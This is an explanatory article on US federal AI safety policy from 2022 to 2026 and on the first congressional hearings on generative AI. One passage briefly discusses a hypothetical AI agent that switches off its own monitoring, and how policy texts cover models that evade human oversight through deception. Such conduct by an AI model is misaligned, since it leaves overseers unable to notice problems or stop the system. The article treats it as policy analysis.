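# AI safety policy under the Biden administration and the first congressional hearings on generative AI

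## How the federal government makes AI policy, and where it stood in early 2023

Between October 2022 and January 2025, the administration of President Joe Biden built a federal policy on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) almost entirely without new laws. The White House published a set of principles, collected promises from companies and, in October 2023, issued a long executive order. Federal agencies set up an institute to test AI models and wrote rules for the government's own use of AI. Congress held its first hearings on systems like ChatGPT during the same years but passed no general AI law. On 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order. Some of Biden's policy disappeared with it and some survived, depending in good part on the legal form of each piece.

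### Generative AI and frontier models

Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which use millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. The Congressional Research Service, whose nonpartisan staff do research for Congress, explains in its briefing *Generative Artificial Intelligence* that developers train such a model by running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting the parameters until its performance improves. Most of these models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that tracks how parts of a text depend on one another, even when they are far apart. A single model can handle tasks outside its original training, such as arithmetic and programming, and larger models have shown abilities that their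 developers did not anticipate. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is.

Generative tools already existed when OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web on 30 November 2022. Harris (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a longer briefing for Congress, attributes their sudden spread to several years of technical gains combined with open public access. The access mattered more in Washington, because senators and their constituents could now type in a question and judge the answer for themselves. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, and declined to publish its size or the amount of computation used to train it. Legislators faced a product that could write a legal brief, a phishing email or a school essay. It didn't fall within any single agency's field, and only its makers had the means to examine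 it closely.

Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused. The letter also called for a dedicated regulator, tracking of large stocks of computing power, outside audits, and liability for harm caused by AI. Most of those ideas came up again in Congress within months.

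### The instruments of policy

A president who wants to act on a list like that can choose among several legal forms, which differ in whom they bind and how easily a successor can undo them.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How it is enforced | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone it covers | Agencies and courts, with the penalties in the law | Congress, by a new law; a court, if it is unconstitutional |
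| Agency regulation | Everyone it covers | The agency and the courts | The agency, by a new rulemaking; Congress; a court |
| Executive order | Mainly federal officials; private parties only where the president has legal power over them | The president's control of the agencies; courts, where a statute backs the order | Any later president, at once; usually Congress; a court |
| Presidential memorandum | As for an executive order | As for an executive order | As for an executive order |
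| OMB memorandum | Federal agencies | Oversight by the White House budget office | That office, on its own or on the president's instruction |
| Technical guidance | Nobody directly | No direct enforcement | The agency that issued it, at any time |
| Voluntary commitment | Nobody by law | Publicity; possibly a consumer-protection case over a broken promise | The company |

Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines executive orders (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). An order has the force of law only if it rests on a power the president already has, either under Article II of the Constitution or delegated by Congress. To require something of AI companies, a president therefore has to find an existing statute broad enough to cover it. Biden's lawyers chose the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and gather information from it for national defense.

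A valid executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves, but a successor can revoke it immediately without anyone's approval. Richards gives the example of an order President George H. W. Bush issued in April 1992, which required most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked that revocation in January 2009. Biden similarly reversed several major Trump policies on his first day in office in 2021.

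Congress can break the cycle by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with a series of sanctions on Russia. A president who wants to lift those sanctions must now follow the procedure in the law. Congress can also cancel an order that depends on delegated power, or refuse to fund it. But one study that Richards cites found that Congress had modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders, which is unsurprising, since a president who likes an order can veto a bill to repeal it.

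Presidential memoranda work the same way. The Congressional Research Service cautions in *Presidential Directives* (2019) that the names of these documents matter less legally than they seem to, and that administrations use them differently.

Revoking an executive order does not by itself undo what agencies did under it. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in EO 14179, he told officials to review every action taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". He also gave the budget director 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, which remained in effect until they were revised.

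Regulations are slower to make and remove. An agency must publish a proposal, take public comments (typically for at least 30 days), answer them, and then usually wait another 30 days before the rule takes effect. The same steps apply when it repeals a rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. A new administration that wants to repeal a regulation therefore faces months of procedure and probably a lawsuit, in which a judge can strike down the repeal as arbitrary. Congress can overturn rules through a fast-track resolution under the Congressional Review Act. Rules on military and foreign affairs can skip the comment stage, and the Commerce Department can change export controls quickly for similar reasons.

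An agency can regulate only where Congress has given it authority, and in early 2023 no agency had authority over AI models as such. Regulators could act within their own fields, such as medical devices. Extending an old statute to a new technology became riskier in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

Guidance avoids most of this procedure, so agencies can issue and withdraw it quickly. In general it binds neither the agencies nor the companies they oversee, but its effect in practice is disputed. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) records the complaint that regulators treat their own guidance as law and so coerce companies without public comment. It also records the reply, supported by some empirical research, that critics exaggerate the problem. Courts consider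 a document's effects even when an agency calls it nonbinding. For example, a federal appeals court agreed to review a supposedly nonbinding document from the Environmental Protection Agency because it obliged state permitting authorities to fix and replace weak monitoring rules, with legal consequences for the companies that needed permits. Coercion through guidance is less of a concern for AI, where the main author of federal guidance has been a standards body with no power to punish anyone.

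### Four agencies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce, decides which chips, software and other sensitive goods companies may export and to whom. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), inside the White House, gives agencies binding instructions on management and reviews their significant regulations before publication. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law against companies, and can write regulations, hear cases itself and sue in federal court.

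Throughout the Biden years, the law kept the FTC independent by barring the president from dismissing its commissioners without cause. Trump fired its two Democratic members in March 2025, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. Proposals from 2023 for an independent AI regulator assumed a kind of independence that Congress can probably no longer grant to an agency with powers like the FTC's.

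### Hearings and bills

Creating a regulator requires a statute, and the public part of that work often starts with a hearing. A congressional committee invites witnesses, who submit written testimony, speak briefly and then take questions from members in turn. The committee uses hearings to gather information and to draw the attention of colleagues and the press to a subject. In an investigation, it can compel witnesses to appear and put them under oath. A hearing cannot change the law or bind a company to what its chief executive says there. Members need not use the testimony in drafting a bill, or draft one at all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings*. Most bills can also advance without a hearing.

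A bill needs a series of votes and someone willing to schedule them. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* describes the usual route. A member introduces the bill, and it goes to the committee responsible for the subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and most fail because the chair never takes them up. If the chair does take up a bill, the committee amends it in a session called a markup and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control which bills reach the floor, and a bill they support can pass by simple majority.

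Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where most questions have no limit on debate. Opponents can block a final vote unless three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 senators, vote to end debate. In modern practice, it often takes 60 votes even to begin considering a bill. Both chambers must pass identical text before the bill goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

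Harris counted at least 75 bills in the 2021–2022 Congress that dealt with AI in whole or in part, six of which became law. In the next Congress, members had introduced at least 40 such bills by June 2023 and enacted none.

### What Biden inherited

Federal AI policy before 2021 mostly aimed to promote AI development and use. In 2016 the Obama White House reported a consensus among public commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at the time, and Trump's first administration took a similar view. His February 2019 order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, prioritized research funding, access to government data and worker training. Under the order, OMB issued guidance in 2020 with ten principles for agencies considering AI regulation and warned them against needlessly hampering innovation.

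Trump's order of December 2020 covered the government's own use of AI. It set principles for civilian agencies, including that their AI systems be lawful, accurate, secure and open to monitoring, and it required agencies to keep inventories of their uses. Biden left both orders in place because there was little in them to disagree with.

A few weeks later, on 1 January 2021, Congress enacted the broadest statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as one division of the annual defense bill. Trump had vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and both chambers overrode him. The act set up a national initiative to coordinate AI research across the science agencies, with an advisory committee of outside experts. It also required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023.

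The act also put a definition of AI into federal law. It covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Biden's 2023 order and Trump's 2025 order, EO 14179, both use this definition. Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, which reproduces the statute and Trump's order, notes that Biden's is no longer in force.

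Two smaller laws, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, covered how agencies adopt and manage AI. Both passed as parts of much larger spending or defense bills. None of these statutes required a private company to test a model, report on it or ask permission before releasing it, and that was still true when GPT-4 came out.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
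| 4 October 2022 | The White House publishes the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
| 7 October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips to China |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 26 January 2023 | NIST publishes its AI Risk Management Framework |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 16 May 2023 | A Senate subcommittee questions OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
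| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| 28 March 2024 | OMB issues binding rules for agencies' use of AI |
| 24 October 2024 | Biden signs a national security memorandum on AI |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI |
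| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365, directed against state AI laws |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary government access to frontier models before release |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14434, which replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage |

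## What "AI safety" meant in Washington

Officials in the Biden years used "AI safety" for at least four concerns, often without separating them. One was protecting civil rights and consumers from unfair automated decisions and AI-enabled fraud. Another was product reliability, as when an engineer calls a brake safe. Defense and intelligence officials mostly meant national security, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Many AI researchers meant loss of control, in which people would be unable to correct or stop an advanced AI system. The open letter of March 2023 brought this concern to a much wider audience.

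The four overlap, but they call for different experts and different laws. A statistician can detect bias in a hiring tool by comparing results for different groups of applicants. Testing whether a model helps with a pathogen requires biologists, and perhaps classified information.

### Three documents

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and it is mainly about civil rights. Under its five principles, people should have:

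- safe and effective systems
- protection from algorithmic discrimination
- data privacy
- notice that an automated system is in use, and an explanation of its results
- a human alternative, and a person to turn to when the system fails

The Blueprint was nonbinding guidance. Its principles covered any automated system, AI or not, that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. It treated a system as safe if its makers tested it before use and monitored it afterwards.

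NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) followed three months later and is about how organizations run their AI systems. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, protection of privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. It defines a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions, a definition NIST took from an international engineering standard.

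The framework sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An employer that screens job applicants with AI would *govern* by deciding who answers for the tool and how much risk to accept. It would *map* the tool's uses, the people it affects and the ways it could go wrong. It would *measure* accuracy and bias, and *manage* the results by fixing, restricting or withdrawing the tool. NIST does not set the acceptable level of risk, so two employers could both follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same software. The closest the framework comes to a fixed rule is that an organization should safely stop developing and using a system that is already doing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk until it can manage the danger. The organization still judges for itself whether a system meets that description.

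Biden's EO 14110, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), drew on all four senses. Section 2 gives federal agencies eight principles:

1. AI must be safe and secure.
2. The government should promote innovation and competition.
3. It should support workers.
4. AI policy must advance equity and civil rights.
5. Consumers need protection.
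6. So do privacy and civil liberties.
7. The government should manage the risks of its own AI use.
8. The United States should lead internationally.

The principle on safety and security covers dangers from biotechnology and cyberattacks, tests that systems "function as intended", and labels for AI-generated content. Loss of control appears in section 3, not in any of the eight principles. It is part of the definition of "dual-use foundation model", the class of large general-purpose models that the order's reporting duties mainly concerned.

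### Four cases

| Case | Blueprint | NIST framework | EO 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejects qualified women | Yes, as algorithmic discrimination | Yes, as harmful bias | Yes; it names hiring |
| A criminal clones a voice to commit fraud | Weakly, as foreseeable misuse of a system | Partly; developers should anticipate misuse | Yes; it names fraud and content labels |
| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Only through general wording on unsafe systems | In general terms, as a catastrophic risk | Yes; it names biological weapons |
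| An agent switches off its own monitoring | Only through general wording on monitoring | Partly; operators should be able to deactivate systems | Partly; it names evasion of oversight by deception |

All three documents cover the hiring tool, and NIST gives hiring as an example of a use that might get its own version of the framework. The tool is also an easy case because the harm falls on identifiable people, an employer is responsible, and civil rights law already forbids discrimination in hiring.

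In the fraud case, the software may work perfectly, and the wrongdoer is a caller who will not follow a risk management framework. In EO 14110, the administration promised safeguards against fraud and help in developing labels for AI-generated content, but a label does little against a criminal who removes it or uses a tool that never adds one.

EO 14110 is most specific about the risk of AI helping someone make a pathogen. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covers a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model counts even if its developer has added safeguards, which is sensible because users sometimes get around them. The NIST framework includes an instruction to stop when catastrophic risks are present, but little guidance on how to recognize them. While NIST was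 still drafting the framework, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), at the University of California, Berkeley, began writing supplementary guidance on recognizing such risks.

The agent that disables its monitoring fits worst. NIST recommends monitoring systems while they operate and having a way to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" any that depart from their intended use, but an operator whose monitoring has been disabled may not know when to intervene. The definition in EO 14110 covers models that permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". An agent that openly turned off its monitor because it misread an instruction as permission might not meet that description. A small model would also fall outside the definition, which requires at least tens of billions of parameters and does not by itself prohibit anything.

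### One agenda or several

The Biden administration handled all of this as a single agenda. The framework and the order between them supply most of the argument for doing so:

1. Different AI harms have common causes. AI systems are hard to understand, their behavior can shift as data change, and developers often don't know how customers will use them.
2. The same practices reduce many of these harms: testing before release, monitoring afterwards, keeping records and making someone responsible.
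3. Working on one problem alone can make another worse. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which affects fairness.
4. AI cuts across the fields of many agencies, so their work needs coordination from the center.
5. Therefore the government should pursue the different kinds of safety together.

The premise about trade-offs is hard to dispute. The premise about common causes holds for the hiring tool and the agent, which both do something their owners did not intend and might not notice. It doesn't hold for the cloned voice, where the product works and the harm comes from a criminal using it. The premise about common practices is true mainly in general terms. "Test before release" applies to both hiring bias and pathogens, but hardly anyone is qualified to run both tests. The argument is therefore a good case for coordination and shared methods,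 but it doesn't help an agency with a small staff decide what to do first.

Critics of the broad agenda argued that it blurred priorities. EO 14110 does not rank its eight principles, and it directs agencies to follow them "as appropriate". NIST gives the highest priority to risks of serious injury or death but otherwise lets each organization decide how to balance NIST's seven characteristics. Defenders could reply that the government is large enough to do several things at once, since the labor lawyers who work on hiring software would not otherwise be screening models for biological weapons knowledge. The order also set priorities in practice by limiting mandatory reporting to the largest models.

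This breadth was also a political weakness. A single executive order contained both the tests for weapons risks and the commitments on racial equity, so a president who objected to the equity language could revoke everything with one signature. It is impossible to know whether a narrower order would have survived.

Other critics feared that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from harms that people were already suffering. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics, including Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a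 computer scientist who had helped write the Blueprint, told Bordelon that the network steered policymakers toward speculative long-term risks and toward rules that would suit the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the funder.

The reporting showed who paid the fellows, but not that they had changed any particular policy, and the order Biden signed 17 days later weakens the critics' case. It has separate principles on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, and mentions loss of control in one clause of a definition. The critics still have a point about legal force, since the compulsory reports concerned large models and their dangers, while the principles on civil rights relied heavily on guidance and existing law. The best reply is that the order put new duties where the law had a gap. Discrimination in hiring was already illegal in 2023, but no statute required a company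 to tell anyone that its model could help make a pathogen. This reply is weaker for harms that are already illegal but that victims can rarely prove. A rejected applicant, for example, seldom learns how the software scored the application.

### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

Trump's EO 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), uses little of the Biden-era vocabulary. The word "safe" appears only once, in the title of the Biden order. EO 14179 keeps the word "bias" but gives it a different meaning. In the NIST framework, bias includes skewed samples, institutional habits and errors of human judgment, and it can arise without any intent to discriminate. EO 14179 calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It defines neither phrase, but the wording suggests a deliberate political slant.

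Later orders built on the new meaning. One from July 2025 bars the government from using models with such biases, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as its example of a state forcing ideological bias into models. The order says the law might force developers to make a model give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The Blueprint treated the hiring tool's unequal results as the problem, while the December order treats a law against such results as a possible source of bias.

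Revoking Biden's EO 14110 did not affect the NIST framework, which predates the order and rests on the 2020 statute. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The main text of the 2023 framework uses neither "misinformation" nor "climate change", although it does recommend assessing environmental impact. One of its 19 categories covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST's companion guide to generative AI, released in July 2024, does discuss misinformation. The plan does not list fairness or harmful bias for removal, so a revised framework could keep all seven characteristics. In August 2026, NIST's notice above the framework's *Executive Summary* still described the revision as in progress.

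National security remained a concern in federal AI policy under Trump. When he addressed the most capable models again in June 2026, he issued EO 14409, whose title includes "Innovation and Security" but not "safety." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the tasks in that order resemble tasks in Biden's EO 14110. The resemblance alone does not show that Trump's officials borrowed from Biden's.

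On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. He argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and "super" received 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 September, the day of a separate accord with technology companies, he signed EO 14434, which directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes.

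Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the term already had a meaning. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, the kind of system at the center of worries about loss of control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used it that way the same week, when they proposed a ban on superintelligence on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The definition in Trump's order is so broad that a ban on "super intelligence" under it would cover ordinary spam filters.

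That is because the order does not change the legal definition. In the order, "super intelligence" means whatever the 2020 statute defines as artificial intelligence. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The firm warns that federal terms may now diverge from those in state laws and international standards. NIST has begun to adopt the new term. In November 2026 it released a draft report on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems", while the web page of its renamed SI Program still had a heading about "Using AI to Enhance Productivity".

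Changing the definition itself would take an act of Congress. As Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*, the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose wording, including possible changes to the statutory references to AI. The deadline was 28 November 2026, and no draft appears to have become public by early December.

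## The first congressional hearings on generative AI

On 26 January 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a House resolution written by ChatGPT. Lieu had told the chatbot that it was Congressman Ted Lieu and asked it for a resolution supporting congressional attention to AI. His office published the full text in *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The nonbinding resolution would have expressed the House's support for safe and ethical AI. It was 168 words long, according to Roll Call's *Democratic House members use ChatGPT to write resolution and speech* (2023). The same week, Representative Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts used ChatGPT to write a speech for the House floor.

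Rep. Ted Lieu was more worried than the gimmick suggests. He was one of three members of Congress with a computer science degree. That week, he wrote in the New York Times that unregulated AI left him "freaked out".

### Two hearings on 8 March 2023

The first two hearings took place six weeks later, on the same day, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee met at 10 a.m. A House Oversight subcommittee met at 2:19 p.m., and its chair, the South Carolina Republican Nancy Mace, conceded that the senators "beat us by four hours".

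The Senate hearing began with a dispute over a witness. Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, wanted the psychologist Jordan Peterson to testify by video. The chairman, Gary Peters of Michigan, replied that every witness had to appear in person and sit for a staff interview, and that he had received Peterson's name at 8 p.m. on the Friday before the hearing. Johnson read aloud parts of Peterson's statement, which warned of deepfakes and mass surveillance. He also announced that no Republicans would attend, but the committee's official record lists one other Republican, Rick Scott, as present.

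The three witnesses raised many of the issues Congress would discuss for the rest of the year. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, talked about automated decisions. A Michigan system had wrongly classified up to 40,000 people's unemployment claims as fraudulent, leading the state to garnish wages and take money from bank accounts. Another tool rated a reporter a 73 percent match for a company after the reporter answered interview questions in German. Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked Congress to pass a law requiring both agencies and private companies to provide protections like those in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

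Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the government, spoke about national security. He warned that AI could help someone design pathogens more destructive than any in nature. He also suggested that the government consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and how its owners use it.

In the House, Mace read a bland opening statement about ethics and transparency, then revealed that ChatGPT had written every word of it. She believed it was the first such statement at a hearing. The House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023) records four witnesses. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wanted the United States to beat China and online platforms to know who their users were and where content came from. Scott Crowder of IBM spent most of his statement on quantum computing. Merve Hickok of the Center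 for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research group, answered no to the question in the hearing's title, "Are We Ready for a Tech Revolution?" Mace came to the same view in her closing remarks, which CAIDP later quoted.

The most original testimony came from Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He expected very few companies to build the large models, because of the cost, and many others to build products on top of them. A fault in one model could then spread to every product built on it, and it would be hard to say who was legally responsible for the resulting problems, a question Congress has argued about ever since.

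### The hearing of 16 May 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the best-remembered hearing. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of what sounded like his own voice deploring the harm done when technology outpaces regulation. Software trained on his floor speeches had produced the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal then asked what would have happened if the fake had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership. Mace had already used an opening written by ChatGPT in March, but the cloned voice was new and made the danger of impersonation obvious.

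Three witnesses testified under oath: Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies and long criticized the field's methods. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains the full exchange.

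| | Altman | Montgomery | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law should control | Models above a threshold of capability | High-risk uses of AI | Models headed for very wide release |
| Main tools | A license, safety tests, outside audits | Disclosure and impact assessments | Safety review before release, monitoring and recall afterwards |
| Who should enforce it | A new agency | Mainly existing regulators | A new cabinet-level body, and eventually an international one |
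| What he or she feared | Serious harm to the world; manipulation of voters | Misleading content; bias | Persuasive lies on a huge scale; unreliable systems; a few companies shaping beliefs |

When Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she couldn't imagine a licensing scheme that would cover so much, Altman replied that existing models did not need a license. He intended it for future artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a statute would define the models it covered. Altman said the easiest way was to measure the computation used in training, as Biden's executive order later did, but he preferred to test for abilities such as changing people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

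Altman did not readily say what he feared most. Blumenthal quoted Altman's past statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman did not correct him and answered about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. When pressed, Altman said that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", but did not elaborate.

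Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, noted that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from a commission. He asked each witness whether AI needed an agency that could grant and revoke licenses. Altman and Marcus said yes. Montgomery said she didn't think so, and Graham cut her off several times as she tried to explain that existing regulators could handle many of the problems. Later Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked her more gently whether she could imagine needing a specialized agency as well. "Oh, absolutely", she replied. Her two answers are hard to reconcile, which suggests that testimony can depend heavily on how a question is asked.

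Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, didn't trust agencies because he thought the companies they regulate usually end up controlling them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Altman asked whether people could already do that. Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade and that nobody knew how existing law applied to problems such as billions of pieces of false information. When Hawley asked whether he really thought courts were slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways he did.

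The full committee's chairman, Dick Durbin of Illinois, worried that an American agency could control American companies but would have no power over AI arriving from abroad. Altman pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, and argued that the United States had leverage because few companies could supply the necessary chips. Marcus wanted a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but devoted to AI safety. Neither could say how to get other governments to agree, and Marcus admitted that the diplomacy was beyond his expertise.

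Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of Garth Brooks the weekend before the hearing. She asked Altman to promise not to train models on musicians' copyrighted work without consent. He said creators deserved control over their work and a share of the benefits, but he did not make the promise.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that some part of the AI community could get everyone killed. He then asked what two or three rules they would write. Montgomery began with transparency, and Kennedy asked her three times what she meant. Marcus and Altman answered with lists. When Kennedy asked Altman if he would be qualified to run the new regime, Altman said, "I love my current job," and offered to send the names of other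 candidates.

The senators also discussed the open letter that had asked for a six-month pause. Hawley described it as a call to halt all AI development, but Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him, saying that it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus added that he had endorsed the letter "spiritually, not literally" and cared more about slowing mass release than research. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he opposed a pause of fixed length. Booker thought a pause was unrealistic, saying "Nobody's pausing."

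*Oversight of AI* (2023), by lawyers at the firm Gibson Dunn, covers both this hearing and a Homeland Security hearing on government use of AI held the same morning. It reports that senators and witnesses generally agreed that the government should regulate AI, but not on how or how much. Congress largely remained in that position for the next three years.

### The comparison with social media

Almost every senator on the panel brought up social media. Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment" and now had a second chance. Chris Coons of Delaware thought that acting as late again would do far more damage. Graham described a mother whose child was being bullied on an app. She complained three times to the company, which had promised in its terms of use to prevent bullying, and heard nothing. After the child killed herself, the mother could not sue because of Section 230,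 a provision of a 1996 law that generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

Altman accepted the regret but rejected the analogy. He said that ChatGPT was a tool one person used alone, and that a false story written with it still had to spread through another service. He added that OpenAI did not sell advertising and so had no reason to maximize the time people spent using its products, though when Booker asked whether it ever would sell advertising, he said he "wouldn't say never". Marcus instead distinguished between reproducing content and generating it. This distinction is less favorable to AI companies, because a platform can argue that somebody else wrote a post, but the maker of a chatbot will find that harder.

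The senators tended to conflate their regret that Congress had done too little about social media with their regret that it had acted early to grant platforms immunity under Section 230. Only the first regret is an argument for legislating quickly. AI companies appeared to have no such immunity, and Altman didn't claim one, so an injured person could still try an ordinary lawsuit if Congress did nothing. Marcus cautioned that no one could be sure how courts would read Section 230.

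The history better supports the narrower point that early choices are hard to undo. Blumenthal recalled that he had proposed abolishing Section 230 about 15 years earlier, and it was still in force when he spoke.

Two months earlier, in the House, the Virginia Democrat Gerry Connolly had asked why AI would be any different, given that Congress had been so reluctant to regulate social media. Mądry could only hope that it would be. He advised the government to start by questioning the companies closely, because rushed rules might be bad and might still arrive too late.

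### July 2023 and the forecast about biology

Within weeks of the May hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, but it never became law. On 25 July they held another hearing, four days after seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. Blumenthal praised the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and two signatories of the open letter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

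Amodei spoke only briefly about bias, misinformation and the distant possibility of AI that threatens humanity by itself, and focused on biological weapons. He said that making one involves some steps that people cannot learn from textbooks or a search engine, and that the scarcity of this knowledge helps keep everyone safe. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply this knowledge. Existing models could fill in some of the steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years, enabling many more people to carry out a large-scale attack. According to the committee's record of the July hearing, Blumenthal had already shortened this to two years in his opening remarks, and added that it might be less.

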